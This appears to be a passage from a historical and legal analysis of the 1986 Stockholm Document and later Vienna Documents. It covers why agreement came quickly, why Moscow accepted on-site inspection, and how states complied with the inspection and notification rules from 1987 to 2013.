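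The 1988 Act did not give inspectors a right to enter anyone's land. When Britain prepared to ratify the CFE Treaty, its government asked Parliament for rights of "access, entry and inspection" as well as immunities (Hansard 1991). The Stockholm inspectors mostly needed access to training areas and open country, which their hosts could usually arrange without a new law. A commitment to admit foreign inspectors to privately owned buildings, such as data centres, would need legislation unless the owners agreed.

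### Reporting to Congress

Under the United States Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. The Stockholm Document needed no such vote. Congress questioned Barry at length, but it could not reject or amend the text.

The administration also did not have to report the document under the Case Act of 1972, which requires the Secretary of State to send Congress all international agreements other than treaties within 60 days of their entry into force. Schachter quoted a State Department memorandum of 1976 that exempts documents with only "political or moral weight" from this requirement. He saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not require reports on these as well. One of his examples was President Nixon's secret assurance to South Vietnam's president that the United States would retaliate severely if North Vietnam broke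 the Paris peace agreement.

Congress took this step 45 years later, when the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023 amended the Case Act. Since September 2023, the Secretary of State must also report certain non-binding instruments and supply their texts. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The amendment exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A new Vienna Document negotiated by the State Department would probably have to be reported to Congress, while a similar arrangement between defence ministries might not. The amendment requires only that Congress be informed and does not give it a vote.

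### The International Law Commission

No treaty sets out how to recognise, interpret or end a political commitment. The International Law Commission, a UN expert body, drafted the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. According to Schachter, it meant to exclude non-binding agreements and thought it had done so by limiting the convention to agreements "governed by international law". At the conference that adopted the convention, Switzerland proposed excluding political declarations and gentlemen's agreements expressly, because its legal adviser believed that international law did govern them. The amendment failed. The Soviet representative had opposed it because he wanted some of the wartime declarations to count as treaties. Schachter suggests that governments can still apply the convention's rules on interpretation to non-binding texts where the rules are suitable.

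The Commission returned to the subject in 2023, when it put non-legally binding international agreements on its programme and appointed Mathias Forteau, a French professor of law, to prepare its reports. His first report followed in 2024. The Commission usually adopts a text in two readings and gives governments at least a year between them to comment, so in 2026 it was probably still some years from a final result. Its conclusions are unlikely to change the status of the Vienna Document, because the states wrote that status into the text. They could be more useful for agreements like Yalta, whose status governments left open.

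## Why agreement was fast and inspection was accepted

The Stockholm Document took effect 104 days after its official date of 19 September 1986, and it required the Soviet Union to admit foreign military inspectors, which Moscow had refused to do throughout the Cold War. The commitment was politically binding, so no parliament had to approve it and no court could enforce it. That explains most of why the final stage was fast. It explains much less of why Moscow accepted inspections, because Soviet negotiators in Stockholm had rejected inspections for two and a half years while the form of the commitment stayed the same.

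### Years of bargaining, then 104 days

Agreeing on the text was slow. According to Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, a history based on British, French and American archives, the French government first proposed the conference in January 1978. Governments spent almost three years in Madrid on the mandate before the conference opened on 17 January 1984, and the conference itself took just over 32 months. The new rules took effect nearly nine years after the French proposal.

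Only the step from finished text to working rules was quick. The table compares it with the same step for four treaties and the Vienna Document 1990. Among these treaties, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and the adapted CFE Treaty was a 1999 revision that replaced limits on the two alliances with limits on each state.

| Agreement | Binding form | Negotiation | Adopted or signed | In effect | Wait |
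|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | Political | 32 months | 19 September 1986 | 1 January 1987 | 104 days |
| INF Treaty | Legal | 72 months, with a break of about 16 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 176 days |
| Vienna Document 1990 | Political | 20 months | 17 November 1990 | 1 January 1991 | 45 days |
| CFE Treaty | Legal | 20 months | 19 November 1990 | Provisionally 17 July 1992, formally 9 November 1992 | 606 and 721 days |
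| Open Skies Treaty | Legal | 25 months | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 3,570 days |
| Adapted CFE Treaty | Legal | About 34 months | 19 November 1999 | Never | No end |

The politically binding Stockholm Document took longer to negotiate than the legally binding CFE Treaty. Diplomats needed 32 months for the Stockholm Document, which left every army the size it was, and 20 months for the CFE Treaty, which limited the weapons of 22 states. Negotiators could also write legally binding rules quickly when their leaders had set a date. A month before the CFE signing, the two sides still disagreed on how to calculate the number of inspections, and President Bush had said he would not come to the Paris summit unless the treaty was ready. The American negotiator Lynn Hansen and his Soviet counterpart therefore wrote the last parts of the verification rules alone in Hansen's New York hotel room,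 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, which reproduces interviews with officials from both countries.

The political documents saved time after negotiations ended. Governments negotiated the Vienna Document 1990 and the CFE Treaty in the same city over the same 20 months and finished them two days apart. The Vienna Document then took effect in 45 days, while the treaty took 721.

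How long a treaty had to wait to enter into force depended heavily on how many states had to ratify it. The INF Treaty needed only two ratifications. The United States Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and its wait was only 72 days longer than the Stockholm Document's. The CFE Treaty needed ratification by every signatory, and the Soviet Union broke up during the wait. Eight successor states then had to divide the Soviet allowance of weapons among themselves before they could ratify. The Open Skies Treaty could not enter into force until the states that had to accept the most flights had ratified it, and Russia and Belarus did not do so until 2001. NATO governments withheld ratification of the adapted CFE Treaty because Russia still had troops in Georgia and Moldova.

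The more states a treaty has, the less likely they are all to ratify it quickly. If each state had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so would be 81 per cent for two states, about 10 per cent for 22 and 2.5 per cent for 35. This calculation is rough, because governments do watch one another, and a treaty can enter into force before every signatory has ratified. But a rule on announcing exercises is of little use until it binds the state that worries its neighbours.

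States can also apply a treaty provisionally before all of them have ratified it. The CFE states did so from July 1992, when several had still not ratified, but this shortened a two-year wait by less than four months. The Stockholm Document needed no ratification, so its participants could choose when it took effect. They chose 1 January because the annual calendars run from that day, but they could have started sooner.

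### A treaty for Moscow, inspectors for the West

When the Stockholm conference opened, it was the only East–West arms negotiation still running. The Soviet delegation had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, as NATO prepared to deploy new ones in Western Europe, and the talks on strategic weapons and on forces in Central Europe stopped soon afterwards. Kosaka writes that Moscow hoped to use the conference against the missile deployment. This probably helps explain why the Soviet Union stayed.

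The opening proposals had little in common. NATO wanted states to exchange information about their forces, forecast and announce their exercises, invite observers, accept inspections and improve their communications. The Warsaw Pact wanted a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty renouncing force, a freeze on military budgets, a European ban on chemical weapons and nuclear-free zones. It listed some development of the Helsinki measures last.

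Moscow was thus asking for a treaty on a promise that nobody could verify and that was already in the United Nations Charter. It was much less willing to accept on-site inspection. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, called it "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* (1986). So Moscow would have signed a treaty that did not require inspections, and did not start out preferring informal commitments.

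In April 1984 Western European governments offered to discuss the non-use of force if the East would discuss specific military measures. President Reagan made the same offer to Konstantin Chernenko, the Soviet leader, that month and repeated it publicly in June. By December the conference had two working groups that reflected this bargain. In September 1985, ahead of the Geneva summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the American and Soviet ambassadors outlined the contents of a final document, leaving out subjects with no prospect of agreement, such as no first use. All thirty-five states accepted the new working arrangement in October as a "gentlemen's agreement". Moscow had wanted a treaty but in the end received a political restatement of the ban on force.

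Inspection remained the hard question. When Gorbachev suggested in early 1986 that the Soviet Union might accept on-site inspection, his diplomats in Stockholm said that he meant for disarmament agreements and that inspection was not "appropriate" for confidence-building measures. Barry reported this to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that spring, but predicted that Moscow would give way because it wanted an agreement. An American delegate later told the Los Angeles Times that Moscow gave way because it wanted the next review meeting, due in Vienna that November, to lead to a European disarmament conference, and knew this would not happen without a confidence-building agreement in Stockholm first.

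Western governments differed in how firmly they insisted on inspection. Barry told the Commission that without inspection there would be no agreement. In May 1986 the United States had blocked the final text of another CSCE meeting, in Bern, and Barry thought this made his own threats to walk away more credible. The Bern veto disappointed West Germany, which began drafting a compromise to help Stockholm succeed. Britain had started on its own compromise in mid-May, before the Bern meeting ended. Kosaka describes a German draft of 25 June that dropped NATO's demand for an exchange of military information and strengthened the rules for observers as a substitute for inspection. NATO endorsed an amended version by mid-July, and the British and German ambassadors gave it to the Soviet ambassador. According to Kosaka, this version did not include inspection either. In public, the State Department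 still called inspection essential to any agreement.

Moscow changed its position that summer. The Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, had told Gorbachev in December 1985 that accepting one or two inspections a year would convince the West of Soviet good intentions without harming the Soviet military position. On 26 June 1986 Gorbachev, unusually, brought Grinevsky to a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and backed him against Marshal Akhromeyev. In a 1994 interview reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Grinevsky recalled that Akhromeyev would "explode" at such proposals, which he considered a danger to the state, and that Gorbachev would then mediate until everyone agreed.

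On 19 August Grinevsky told the conference that the Soviet Union could agree to inspections. He offered one or two a year, limited to activities that required notification, such as manoeuvres and transfers. He refused to open every movement outside the barracks to inspection. Akhromeyev confirmed the offer in person about ten days later. The Los Angeles Times reported that he was the first chief of the Soviet General Staff to visit a Western country. He had been the offer's main opponent, so sending him to confirm it may also have made it harder for the military to back out.

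Moscow had earlier insisted that inspection be accompanied by a permanent consultative body, where states would discuss doubts about one another's activities. Barry told the Commission that NATO's defence ministries disliked the idea because it might hamper the alliance in a crisis. Some allies had considered accepting it only because they thought it would make inspection easier for Moscow to accept. Once the Soviet Union accepted inspection without such a body, the neutral states that had promoted it lost interest too. A government that seriously feared abusive inspections would probably have kept a forum for contesting them. Moscow dropped the demand easily, which fits Barry's view that it had mainly wanted a voice in NATO's decisions.

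Negotiators spent the last weeks on numbers. In one dispute, the East wanted a "passive" inspection quota, which limits how many inspections a state must accept, and the West an "active" one, which limits how many a state may request. With a passive quota of three a year, the seven Warsaw Pact states together would have to accept at most 21 inspections. With an active quota of three, NATO's sixteen members could request 48, all of them on Soviet territory. British and Soviet diplomats agreed on a passive quota of three. The threshold for giving notice took longest to settle. Moscow had proposed 18,000 troops and NATO 6,000, and five ambassadors, from Britain, West Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union and Poland, worked out the final figures of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

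### Explanations based on the form of the commitment

Moscow refused inspection in January 1984 and accepted it in August 1986, so an explanation has to include something that changed between those dates. The states had already settled the agreement's political form in the Madrid mandate of September 1983. Everybody knew from the first day in Stockholm that the agreement would need no ratification, would be easy to leave and would cut no forces. Soviet negotiators still refused inspection for 31 months, so these conditions cannot have been enough to produce agreement, though they may have been necessary.

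Ratification hardly mattered to Moscow, since the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, did not reject treaties the leadership had signed. It mattered more to Washington, where the Senate had never approved SALT II. Members of the Commission, which included several senators, asked Barry's delegation why the United States should accept a Stockholm agreement before Moscow had improved its record on human rights. In a treaty debate, senators could have made such improvement a condition of their votes. They might well have approved the text eventually, as they did the INF Treaty, but probably not in 104 days.

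Ease of exit is a weaker explanation than it looks, because treaties have exits too. The INF Treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, and the CFE Treaty on 150 days'. More importantly, a government that leaves an agreement cannot take back what inspectors have already seen and photographed. Akhromeyev's objection concerned military secrets, so a right to leave later would not have met it. Grinevsky argued with him about how much inspectors would see and what the West would conclude from being let in.

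The mandate had more effect, mainly by keeping subjects out of the talks. The East pressed for notice of independent naval and air exercises. The American delegation held that these were outside the mandate, and Gorbachev dropped the naval part in January 1986. The Americans used the same argument against the nuclear and budget proposals. On inspection, however, the mandate required only "adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content", so Moscow could argue that modest measures needed only modest verification, without inspectors.

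The timetable attached to the mandate probably mattered as much as its wording. The conference had to report to the Vienna meeting in November, and it was due to end on 19 September, the day the American and Soviet foreign ministers were to meet in Washington. Any government that wanted a second phase, a good summit or a success had to reach agreement by then. The deadline made governments decide in September, but it did not guarantee that they would agree. The Bern meeting had also had a deadline, four months earlier, and had ended in failure.

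### No cuts in forces, and little access

Agreements that leave armies as they are seem easier to accept than disarmament. The talks on reducing forces in Central Europe support this, since by 1986 they had lasted 13 years without an agreement. But the Soviet Union had found inspection harder to accept without disarmament. In *Verification*, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, explain that in the 1950s Moscow feared inspectors would collect intelligence while no disarmament took place. It rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for this reason, arguing that the United States could use the information to aim its nuclear weapons. On this view, inspection was acceptable only in return for real reductions, and full inspection only under complete disarmament.

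By that standard Stockholm was among the least likely places for Moscow to admit inspectors. In early 1986 its diplomats argued that inspection might be appropriate for disarmament agreements but not for confidence-building. But the doctrine was less rigid than it looked. Kokeyev and Androsov trace the first official Soviet proposal for on-site inspection to March 1928, when the United States opposed inspection by foreign bodies. They have an interest in showing a long Soviet tradition of openness, but the 1928 draft suggests that each government's view of inspectors depended on its situation.

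The absence of cuts also helped by reducing how much the West needed to inspect. Barry wrote to the Commission that inspection of an arms reduction agreement would have to be more demanding. A state that hides one exercise deprives its neighbours of a warning that may or may not matter, but a state that hides 2,000 tanks under a treaty that has cut everyone else's gains a lasting advantage. NATO could accept four inspectors for 48 hours at Stockholm, but would not have accepted this in a treaty on reductions.

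Tight limits on access are the best supported of the explanations that concern the agreement itself. In Moscow, Grinevsky argued for inspection on the ground that one or two visits would do no harm, and the Soviet military spent its last weeks of bargaining on the quota, the aircraft and the closed areas. These limits seem to have decided how much inspection Moscow accepted and perhaps how the General Staff came to tolerate it. They do not explain why Moscow accepted any inspection. NATO would surely have discussed a small quota in 1984, but Gromyko had rejected the principle of inspection.

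### Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty as a test

The change was in the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and replaced Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze that summer. Grinevsky attributed the new policy to the economy. The Soviet Union needed time and resources, and to improve relations with the West it had to reduce Western fear of its army. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky with overcoming opposition from the military and the KGB.

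Gorbachev's arrival does not by itself explain why Moscow accepted inspection, which it did 17 months after he took office. Hotta finds that Soviet diplomacy changed little even after his sweeping disarmament declaration of January 1986, and that the foreign ministry and the General Staff were still fighting over the Stockholm talks later that year. Hotta concludes that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not decisive, although Moscow's initial secrecy about it had caused alarm abroad and made it a plausible cause.

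Most accounts of the breakthrough come from participants, who tend to favour their own side. Barry mainly credited NATO's unity, while Grinevsky emphasised the argument he had won in the Politburo. Kosaka gives much of the credit to Western European governments, but acknowledges that his archives, largely from London and Paris, inevitably highlight their role. His own chronology limits how much the European package can explain. Gorbachev backed Grinevsky on 26 June, before the package reached the Soviet delegation, and in July that package offered Moscow an agreement without inspectors. A government that wanted only to concede as little as possible would have tried to accept it. American pressure is still a plausible part of the explanation, because Washington could have vetoed the result, as it had in Bern.

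The INF Treaty is the best test of whether it mattered to Moscow that the Stockholm Document was only politically binding, because Gorbachev accepted more intrusive inspection in a legally binding agreement less than 15 months later. The treaty required the two governments to destroy 2,692 missiles. Besides the 20 short-notice visits a year already described, it let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. Moscow would probably have refused these terms if it had accepted inspectors at Stockholm only because that agreement was not legally binding.

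Two features of the INF Treaty weaken the comparison. Its inspectors could visit only sites that the parties had listed, whereas a Stockholm team could name any area in the zone and was kept out only of closed installations. The treaty was also signed after American officers had inspected Soviet troops near Minsk under the Stockholm Document, and the experience of Stockholm inspections may have made it easier to accept. In 1986 Barry expected that experience to help in designing ways to verify arms reductions, and Hansen later said that Stockholm had been as important to the Europeans in the CFE talks as the INF Treaty was.

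Still, early in 1986, before Moscow accepted inspection at Stockholm, Soviet diplomats were readier to admit inspectors under a binding agreement that cut weapons than under a political one that did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weaker legal status made inspection acceptable. The political form did allow inspections to start early and include many states. Inspectors were working under the Stockholm Document in 1987, while inspections under the INF Treaty had to wait for ratification and began in the summer of 1988. Neutral states such as Sweden and Austria, which had no part in the INF Treaty, had the same right to inspect under the Stockholm Document as the superpowers.

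### Why states choose informal agreements

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that a treaty makes a promise more credible because a state stakes its reputation on keeping it. Informal agreements are more ambiguous, which states find useful. With an informal agreement, states can avoid a formal, visible pledge and the obstacles to ratification, agree quickly and quietly, and keep the freedom to change or renounce what they have agreed.

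Only part of Lipson's account fits the Stockholm Document. The states did avoid ratification, and they could leave without notice. But their pledge was public and unequivocal. Thirty-five governments negotiated it in front of the press and undertook to publish the text in every participating state. The form also did not make the text easy to change, since amendments need consensus. Lipson's account better fits secret understandings, such as the one that helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

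The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal separate the legal strength of an agreement into three parts: how far it obliges states, how precise it is, and how far it delegates decisions to a third party such as a court. They argue that states choose softer forms partly because these take less effort to negotiate and limit sovereignty less. The Stockholm Document is very precise but creates no legal obligation and delegates nothing. The participating states kept some sovereignty by avoiding courts and treaties, but they gave up a good deal of it by letting foreign officers fly over their territory.

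Guzman, a legal scholar, treats soft law and the absence of monitoring as similar puzzles, because both make a state's promise less credible. The Stockholm states gave up legal force but insisted on inspection, which supplied some of the credibility that a treaty would have given. *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) reviews Guzman's argument that a treaty is like a promise written on special red paper, which everyone understands to be more serious. States can make a commitment stricter or looser in many other ways, so its overall strength is what matters. Raustiala partly agrees. On this view, the INF Treaty and the Stockholm Document differ less than their labels suggest, since each relied on inspectors more than on any court.

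There is little systematic evidence for any of these theories. Koremenos (2014) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's insights. Such a test has to account for the possibility that states choose the form to suit what they already accept. If governments use political commitments for easy promises and treaties for hard ones, political commitments will look fast and trouble-free even if the form contributes nothing.

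The agreements of November 1990 suggest that this happens, since the same governments put disclosure and visits into the Vienna Document and limits on weapons into the CFE Treaty. The objection has less force for Stockholm, because the states chose a politically binding form in 1983, three years before they knew whether the result would include inspection, although they did know that it would not include cuts.

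The objection also affects the comparison between the Vienna Document's 45 days and the CFE Treaty's 721 days. Some of the difference came from a dispute over which forces the treaty limited. After the signing, the Soviet military claimed that three army divisions now belonged to the navy's coastal defences and were therefore exempt. Western governments withheld ratification until Moscow gave way in June 1991. A political document that took effect in 45 days would have avoided that delay, but Western governments would have had no ratification to withhold, which is how they won the argument.

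## Compliance from 1987 to 2013

Between 1987 and 2013, most states followed the Stockholm and Vienna rules most of the time. The main exceptions came during the wars in the former Yugoslavia and the former Soviet Union. Peacetime disputes were usually about how to count troops or how far a training area extended, and they began with the earliest inspections.

### The first inspection, near Minsk

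The Soviet Union announced an exercise of 15,000 troops near Minsk for late August 1987, too few to oblige it to invite observers. The Los Angeles Times reported that American intelligence doubted the figure because parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division were taking part. Two full divisions would have had 23,000 to 25,000 men, based on Blackwill and Legro's estimate of a Soviet division's strength. More than a third of those men might have stayed in barracks, or Moscow might have understated the number to keep observers away.

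The American military attaché's office in Moscow passed on the request, and the Soviet authorities agreed almost immediately. The United States Air Force flew four army officers in from Frankfurt, and a Soviet navigator joined the aircraft on the way.

The Los Angeles Times wrongly dates the inspection to the end of September and wrongly puts Minsk in western Ukraine. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Phase III and IV of the Vienna Review Meeting* (1988) reprints a statement by Ambassador Robert Frowick, deputy head of the American delegation at the CSCE review meeting in Vienna. According to Frowick, the inspection took place in the Belorussian Military District, began at 08:45 GMT on 28 August 1987 and ended exactly 48 hours later, two days before the exercise did. Frowick spoke on 22 September, the day the United States circulated its report in Vienna, so the newspaper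 may have confused the date of the report with that of the inspection.

The officers toured for two days by jeep and helicopter. They did not see inside any command posts or communications units, but they brought back about a thousand photographs and four sets of tape-recorded notes. The United States concluded from these that the exercise matched its announced purpose and that troop numbers during the visit were "considerably below" the announced level.

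The Americans had gone to check whether Moscow had understated its troop numbers, and found that it had overstated them. If the true number was below 13,000, Moscow may not have been required to give notice, unless the exercise had 300 tanks or troop numbers reached 13,000 on other days. The inspectors saw only the two middle days of the eight-day exercise, but a large concealed force would have been hard to move out before the visit and back afterwards. Frowick praised the Soviet officers' co-operation and said the inspection had raised some questions of procedure and interpretation, which he did not list.

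Neutral governments were less satisfied with the American side of the inspection. The Swiss delegate asked what reasons a state should give when it requests one. Frowick answered that the United States had cited paragraph 66, which allows a state to inspect when it has doubts about compliance. Washington had in effect cited its right to inspect without explaining its doubts. Frowick told the meeting that they concerned the size and scope of the exercise, but that was three weeks after the event.

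The Swedish delegate complained that the report was late. It had taken 23 days, which Frowick attributed to developing and sorting the photographs, the inspectors' rest and debriefings, and the interest of senior officials. He saw no "inordinate delay" but agreed that later reports could come faster. The delay did no harm for a routine exercise, but in a crisis a government without satellites would have needed the inspectors' findings within days, and its only way to get them under the rules would have been to call Washington.

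### Turkey and Iron Forge

That autumn the Soviet Union responded in kind by asking to inspect an exercise in Turkey, and the Turkish government agreed. From 28 to 30 October Soviet officers inspected Iron Forge, an American exercise in West Germany, which led to the first serious dispute over numbers.

The notice for Iron Forge listed 11,650 troops, all from the United States First Armored Division. While the inspectors were there, other American soldiers were training at Grafenwöhr and Hohenfels, two permanent ranges inside the specified area. The West German hosts said this was routine firing practice unrelated to Iron Forge. The Soviet inspectors visited both ranges but apparently still counted the troops there as part of the exercise. In early December the Soviet general Tatarnikov raised the discrepancy in Vienna, and the American delegation took this to imply that the Americans might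 have deliberately announced a false figure.

Colonel William Lofgren, the delegation's military adviser, replied on 10 December with detailed figures, which the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe also reprints. Grafenwöhr had held between 3,500 and 4,200 American troops on those days, and Hohenfels about 2,000. Most of the troops at Grafenwöhr belonged to another division, and the 268 from the First Armored Division were learning to use new equipment. Lofgren appealed to a "rule of reason" and regretted having to clear the matter up less than 48 hours after the INF Treaty was signed.

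Lofgren did not explain why the count mattered, but it appears to have determined whether the United States and West Germany had to arrange for observers, which was required at 17,000 troops. If the troops at both ranges are included, the total is between 17,150 and 17,850. If only the 4,000 or so troops that Tatarnikov mentioned are included, it is 15,650, which is below the threshold.

The American account is plausible because firing ranges of this kind are in use nearly all year. But the Soviet inspectors could not have verified it, since they had no right to see which troops were under which command. The dispute ended with both governments' statements on the record.

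### Eighteen inspections

Five inspections took place in 1987, and by the eve of the new Vienna negotiations, which opened in March 1989, there had been 18.

East and West German news agencies followed one of them closely, and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report* (1988), a United States government series of translations, collects their dispatches. Some 14,000 Soviet and 500 East German soldiers exercised south of Berlin from 8 to 14 August 1988. Four West German officers arrived 36 hours after their government's request, the longest wait the rules allowed, and saw only the last two days of the exercise. East Germany supplied the two helicopters and two cross-country vehicles they had asked for. Their leader, Colonel Otto Grote, told reporters that everyone had been "very businesslike" and that such visits built confidence, but he would not assess the exercise.

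Grote did say that two Soviet divisions had taken part. As at Minsk, two divisions were in the field and the declared total was below 17,000. Soviet commanders may have preferred exercises just small enough to need no observers, or they may have trained with reduced units to save money. Two cases are too few to tell. In both, the inspecting state used its right to inspect an exercise that was too small to require observers, so inspections partly made up for NATO's failure to lower the observer threshold in Stockholm.

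The inspecting states' reports suggest that in all 18 cases both sides meant to apply the rules as agreed. There were occasional rumours that some inspections had kept to the letter of the agreement but not its spirit. Rumours are weak evidence, but so are official reports on this point, because a government that hopes for good treatment on its next visit has a reason to omit small irritations.

British officers attended every exercise open to observers up to the spring of 1988. In October 1989 Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, told Parliament that in Britain's experience Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the Stockholm Document (Hansard 1989).

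### Routine visits after 1990

Inspections became much more common in the 1990s. There were more states to inspect, and a request no longer needed a reason. Wikipedia gives averages of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year from 1992 to 2012. These figures are not an official count, but the quotas provide a rough check on them.

In 1994, 50 states each had to accept up to three inspections a year, or 150 in total. This count excludes Yugoslavia, which was suspended, and the United States and Canada, whose home territory lies outside the zone. An average of 90 inspections would have used 60 per cent of the total, which is plausible because there was little reason to inspect very small states such as Monaco and San Marino. The 45 evaluation visits would average less than one per state, although the largest armies had to accept several. On these figures, the visits were well within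 what the rules allowed.

The numbers are weak evidence of how many violations the visits could have caught. As armies shrank and the notification thresholds stayed the same, inspectors increasingly visited areas where no notifiable activity was under way. These visits still let officers see another army's training grounds and gave the armed forces on both sides practice in handling inspections. According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, American teams preparing for inspections under the CFE Treaty received briefings that included findings from Vienna Document inspections and satellite imagery of the site.

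### Four wars

In June 1991 the Yugoslav army moved against Slovenia, which had just declared independence. The procedure for questioning unusual military activity had been in force for six months. Austria used it to demand an explanation from Belgrade, and the states met at the Conflict Prevention Centre on 1 July. The fighting in Slovenia ended within days, mainly because the European Community mediated, and a much larger war followed in Croatia. The procedure worked as written, but it could only require Yugoslavia to answer questions.

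In July 1992 the other states suspended Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over its part in the war in Bosnia. This penalty also meant that they could no longer question Belgrade in their meetings on compliance. Forces that belonged to no participating State did much of the fighting in Bosnia. When the war ended, the Bosnian Serbs and the other parties to the peace agreement accepted separate confidence-building measures, concluded in January 1996 and modelled on the Vienna Document.

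Russia's first war in Chechnya was a clearer case of non-compliance. Russian troops entered the republic on 11 December 1994, five days after an OSCE summit in Budapest. Chechnya lay inside the zone of application, and the force numbered tens of thousands, several times the 9,000 troops at which a state had to give notice of a concentration. Russia apparently did not give notice by 30 October, as the rules required. Moscow called the operation a restoration of constitutional order on its own territory, but the duty to give notice made no exception for a state's own territory, where most exercises take place. The drafters, however, had been thinking of manoeuvres and threats to neighbours, and a government about to attack an armed opponent is unlikely to tell 52 others six weeks ahead. The second Chechen war was under way when the states adopted the Vienna Document 1999 in Istanbul.

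Armenian forces won control of Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan, in a war that ended with a ceasefire in 1994. Inspections there faced a practical obstacle as well as a political one, because a host must escort the inspectors and Azerbaijan could not take them into an area it did not control. Armenia was not formally the host either, since it did not claim the region as its own territory. The forces stationed there could therefore train for two decades with little prospect of a Vienna Document inspection.

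The best-documented disputes over the region concern the CFE Treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011), an annual report to Congress, covers the year to November 2010. Azerbaijan had suspended certain notifications, arguing that it could not meet all its obligations while part of its territory was occupied. Its own data showed that it also exceeded its treaty limits by more than 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces. Armenia had apparently failed to declare equipment it received from Russia. Azerbaijan's case suggests that a government may keep reporting its weapons after it stops observing the limits on them.

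Before the war in Georgia in August 2008, Russia held an exercise called Kavkaz-2008 ("Caucasus 2008") on its side of the Caucasus mountains. Russia reported about 8,000 troops, 1,000 below the threshold for notice, so by its own count it had no duty to announce the exercise. An inspection in July might have exposed an undercount, since the area and dates were public. The exercise ended on 2 August. Within a week, Georgian forces attacked the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russia sent a much larger force across the border. The notification procedure, which required 42 days' notice, did not suit either army's operations in those days.

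After the war Russia recognised the breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states and kept troops in both. Russia no longer regarded the territory as Georgian, and Georgia could not escort inspectors there, the same problem that had arisen in Nagorno-Karabakh.

### When Russia suspended the treaty but kept the document

These wars did not stop the yearly exchange of data, which for some years held up better than the legally binding exchange under the CFE Treaty. In July 2007 Russia gave notice that it would suspend the treaty, and from 12 December it sent no treaty data and refused all treaty inspections. The U.S. Department of State held that neither the treaty nor customary international law justified this. For 2010, the department could certify only 25 of the treaty's 30 parties as compliant, with Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Armenia and Azerbaijan the exceptions.

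Russia nevertheless supplied data under the Vienna Document 1999 for both January 2009 and January 2010. The State Department used the data to check compliance with a separate agreement between Russia and Ukraine. The 2009 figures appeared to show more Russian naval combat aircraft in Ukraine than that agreement allowed, but the 2010 figures did not. Russia's own entries for January 2010 in the Global Exchange of Military Information, another politically binding OSCE exchange, indicated a considerable amount of heavy equipment in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, almost certainly from two units previously based in southern Russia.

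Russia probably dropped the legally binding CFE Treaty before the politically binding Vienna Document because of what each required. The CFE Treaty capped Russia's tanks and artillery, with special limits on its northern and southern flanks that it had been exceeding for years. The Vienna Document required Russia to describe those forces but let it station them where it liked, and in return Russia received the other states' figures.

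The Vienna Document was a poor substitute for the CFE Treaty. Under the treaty, the United States had also received half-yearly figures for the flanks and reports whenever a unit's heavy equipment changed by 10 per cent. Without them, the State Department had to rely partly on the Russian press to track equipment moving into Georgia.

Before the suspension, the compliance disputes with Russia had mostly been narrower. The State Department's list includes armoured vehicles that Russia had wrongly classed as ambulances, inaccurate site diagrams, and an American inspection that Russia refused in 2006 because the two countries disagreed over whether it counted against the quota. Belarus insisted that the host decides where a declared site ends, while the United States wanted to use the outermost fence or natural boundary. The 1987 dispute over Iron Forge was about a similar question. Belarus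 was otherwise fairly open, and in 2010 it accepted five paid NATO inspections beyond its quota.

### What compliance cost in calm years

For most of this period, complying with the Vienna Document took governments little more than some staff time. By comparison, early estimates in 1988 were that the United States would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year for inspections under the INF Treaty. The limits on large exercises were also easy to keep, since after 1991 few European armies had the money or the wish to exercise 40,000 troops.

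A state's compliance when the rules are easy to follow is weak evidence of what it will do when they are hard to follow. Suppose other governments think a state is equally likely to be reliable, meaning that it would keep the rules even in a crisis, or an opportunist, which keeps them only while they are easy to follow. In a calm year, a reliable state complies with a probability of 99 per cent and an opportunist with 95 per cent. Twenty calm years without a violation then multiply the odds that the state is an opportunist by (0.95/0.99)²⁰, or 0.44, which lowers the probability from 50 to about 30 per cent. If an opportunist is as likely as a reliable state to comply in calm years, the record does not change the probability at all.

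A state's conduct in one crisis is stronger evidence of its reliability than years of compliance in peacetime. If a reliable state keeps the rules in nine crises out of ten and an opportunist in only two, a single crisis in which a state complies lowers the probability that it is an opportunist from 50 to 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but crisis conduct remains the stronger evidence whenever the two kinds of state behave almost alike in peacetime. By this reasoning, Russia's failure to give notice in Chechnya should have counted for more in Western assessments than the years of punctual data that followed. Western governments had some excuse for discounting it, because Russia was fighting inside its own borders and had not used the missing notice to threaten a neighbour.

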